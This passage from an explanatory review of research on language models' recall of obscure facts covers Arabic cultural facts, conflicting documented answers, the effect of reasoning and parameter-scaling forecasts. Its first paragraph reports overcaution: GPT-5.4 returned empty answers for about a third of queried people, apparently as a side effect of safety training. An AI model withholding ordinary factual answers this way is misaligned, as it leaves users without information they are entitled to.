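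Low recall on this test can also mean that a model did not return facts it has stored. With little reasoning, Claude Opus 4.6 returned an empty list for 90 of 500 entities and had a recall of 17.2%. With more reasoning, it returned only 15 empty lists and its recall rose to 30.6%. GPT-5.4 returned nothing for 32 of 100 people, which Giordano and Razniewski suspect is a side effect of safety training. The results are therefore better evidence of what models output than of what they store. They also seem to be the most recent published results split by popularity for a leading commercial model, since the same study tested GPT-5.5 without splitting its results.

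### Three-quarters of a million Arabic facts

Aijaz, Ranjan and colleagues (2026) tested less familiar material in *Ignorance Is Shared, Knowledge Is Private* and reached nearly the opposite conclusion from Calderon and colleagues. They generated 791,060 facts about Arab culture from Arabic Wikipedia, each with one question in Arabic and one in English. Five open models with 8 to 120 billion parameters answered every question eight times. A fact counted as known if at least 75% of the valid answers were right, and as unknown if fewer than 25% were.

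Depending on the model and language, 67% to 93% of the facts were unknown. These figures are probably a few points too high because the automatic grading sometimes rejected correct answers. Popularity made little difference. For Gemma 4 12B in Arabic, the unknown share fell from 91% for the least viewed tenth of articles to 82% for the most viewed. Even in the most viewed tenth, at least 58% of the facts were unknown for each model.

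The models also lacked many of the same facts. When two models from different families were compared, 75% to 91% of the facts that at least one lacked were missing from both. Much of this overlap is expected by chance because each model lacks so many facts. If two models each lacked a random 85% of the facts, the overlap would be 0.85² / (1 − 0.15²), or 74%. In Arabic, the overlaps were 7 to 29 percentage points higher than chance, which suggests that the same facts are scarce in the training text of all five models.

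Aijaz and colleagues argue that the unknown facts are missing rather than hard to recall. In 91% to 98% of cases, none of the eight answers was right. A simple classifier could also tell known facts from unknown ones by a model's internal state before it answered. But both results are also consistent with a failure of recall. A model that has stored a fact and can't recall it would also fail eight times, and its internal state might show that it was about to fail. Aijaz and colleagues acknowledge that the facts may be stored but impossible to extract, and say the difference doesn't matter in practice.

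The effect of thinking is better evidence for their view. On a subset of the facts, gpt-oss-120B recalled 11.5% in Arabic with little reasoning and 16.1% with about 20 times as many reasoning tokens. That gain is about 5% of the facts it had missed with little reasoning. This is closer to the share that thinking recovered among WikiProfile's unstored facts than among its stored ones. The comparison is loose, because the models and rules differ and the longest reasoning often ran out of space before reaching an answer. WikiProfile's passage test would give a clearer result and be fairly easy to add, because each Arabic fact comes with a supporting sentence.

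### Facts with more than one documented answer

In *Blind Men and the Elephant*, Pan, Lu and colleagues (2026) built a test, ElephantBench, from web pages that a standard quality filter would remove from training text. It has 1,094 questions on which such pages disagree. For example, one page gives Mother Teresa's birth date as 26 August 1910 and another as 27 August. A reply is complete if it includes every documented answer and no wrong ones, and a failure if it includes a wrong answer or none of the documented ones.

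Kimi K3, the best of 32 models, gave complete replies to 52.4% of the questions and failed on 2.4%. GPT-5.6 Sol gave complete replies to 45.0% and failed on 2.8%. These failure rates are far lower than those on the Arabic facts, but the questions aren't necessarily about obscure entities. Mother Teresa is famous, and each answer needed support from an authoritative source such as Wikipedia. Models tended to miss the less common account of a fact.

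Pan and colleagues counted the documents in their collection that supported each account. When the less common account had one standard deviation more documents, the share of complete replies was about 15 points higher. Failures were also less frequent when the common account had more documents. The link Kandpal and colleagues found between document counts and accuracy therefore seems to apply to competing versions of a single fact too, although Pan and colleagues' counts don't come from the models' training text.

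Thinking helped the larger models more. It raised the share of complete replies by 14 points for GPT-5.6 Sol but slightly lowered it for two small Qwen3.5 models, with 2 billion and 4 billion parameters. In some cases, a model gave both answers without thinking, but with thinking it identified one as the consensus and left out the other.

### How the scaling forecast fared

Kandpal and colleagues' forecast of more than 10¹⁸ parameters relied on the assumptions that accuracy would keep rising linearly with the logarithm of model size and that a wrong answer meant the model was too small.

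Li showed that the straight line also fits newer models well. In mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token, the total number of parameters predicted knowledge better than the number in use (R² of 0.67 compared with 0.41). Parameters that are idle most of the time therefore seem to benefit the model, as one would expect if they store facts.

The WikiProfile results contradict the second assumption. GPT-5 recalled 62% of the facts without thinking and up to 84% with it, although its size was the same. The estimated size also looks far too large for facts of this kind, since Gemma 3 27B stored 76% of them with less than a sixth of the parameters of the largest BLOOM model.

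The same kind of extrapolation gives very different answers for different facts. Within the Gemma 3 family, the share of WikiProfile's facts recalled without thinking rose from 1.0% at 1 billion parameters to 36.8% at 27 billion, or about 25 points for each tenfold increase in size. If that continued, reaching 90% would take

27 billion × 10^((90 − 36.8) / 25) ≈ 3.6 trillion parameters

On the Arabic facts, Gemma 4 knew 6.5% in Arabic with 12 billion parameters and 12.9% with 31 billion, a gain of about 15.5 percentage points for each tenfold increase in parameters. The same calculation then gives roughly 3 quadrillion parameters, about 800 times as many. Two points are weak evidence for any particular number, but they suggest that making models larger is still an impractical way to cover facts this obscure.
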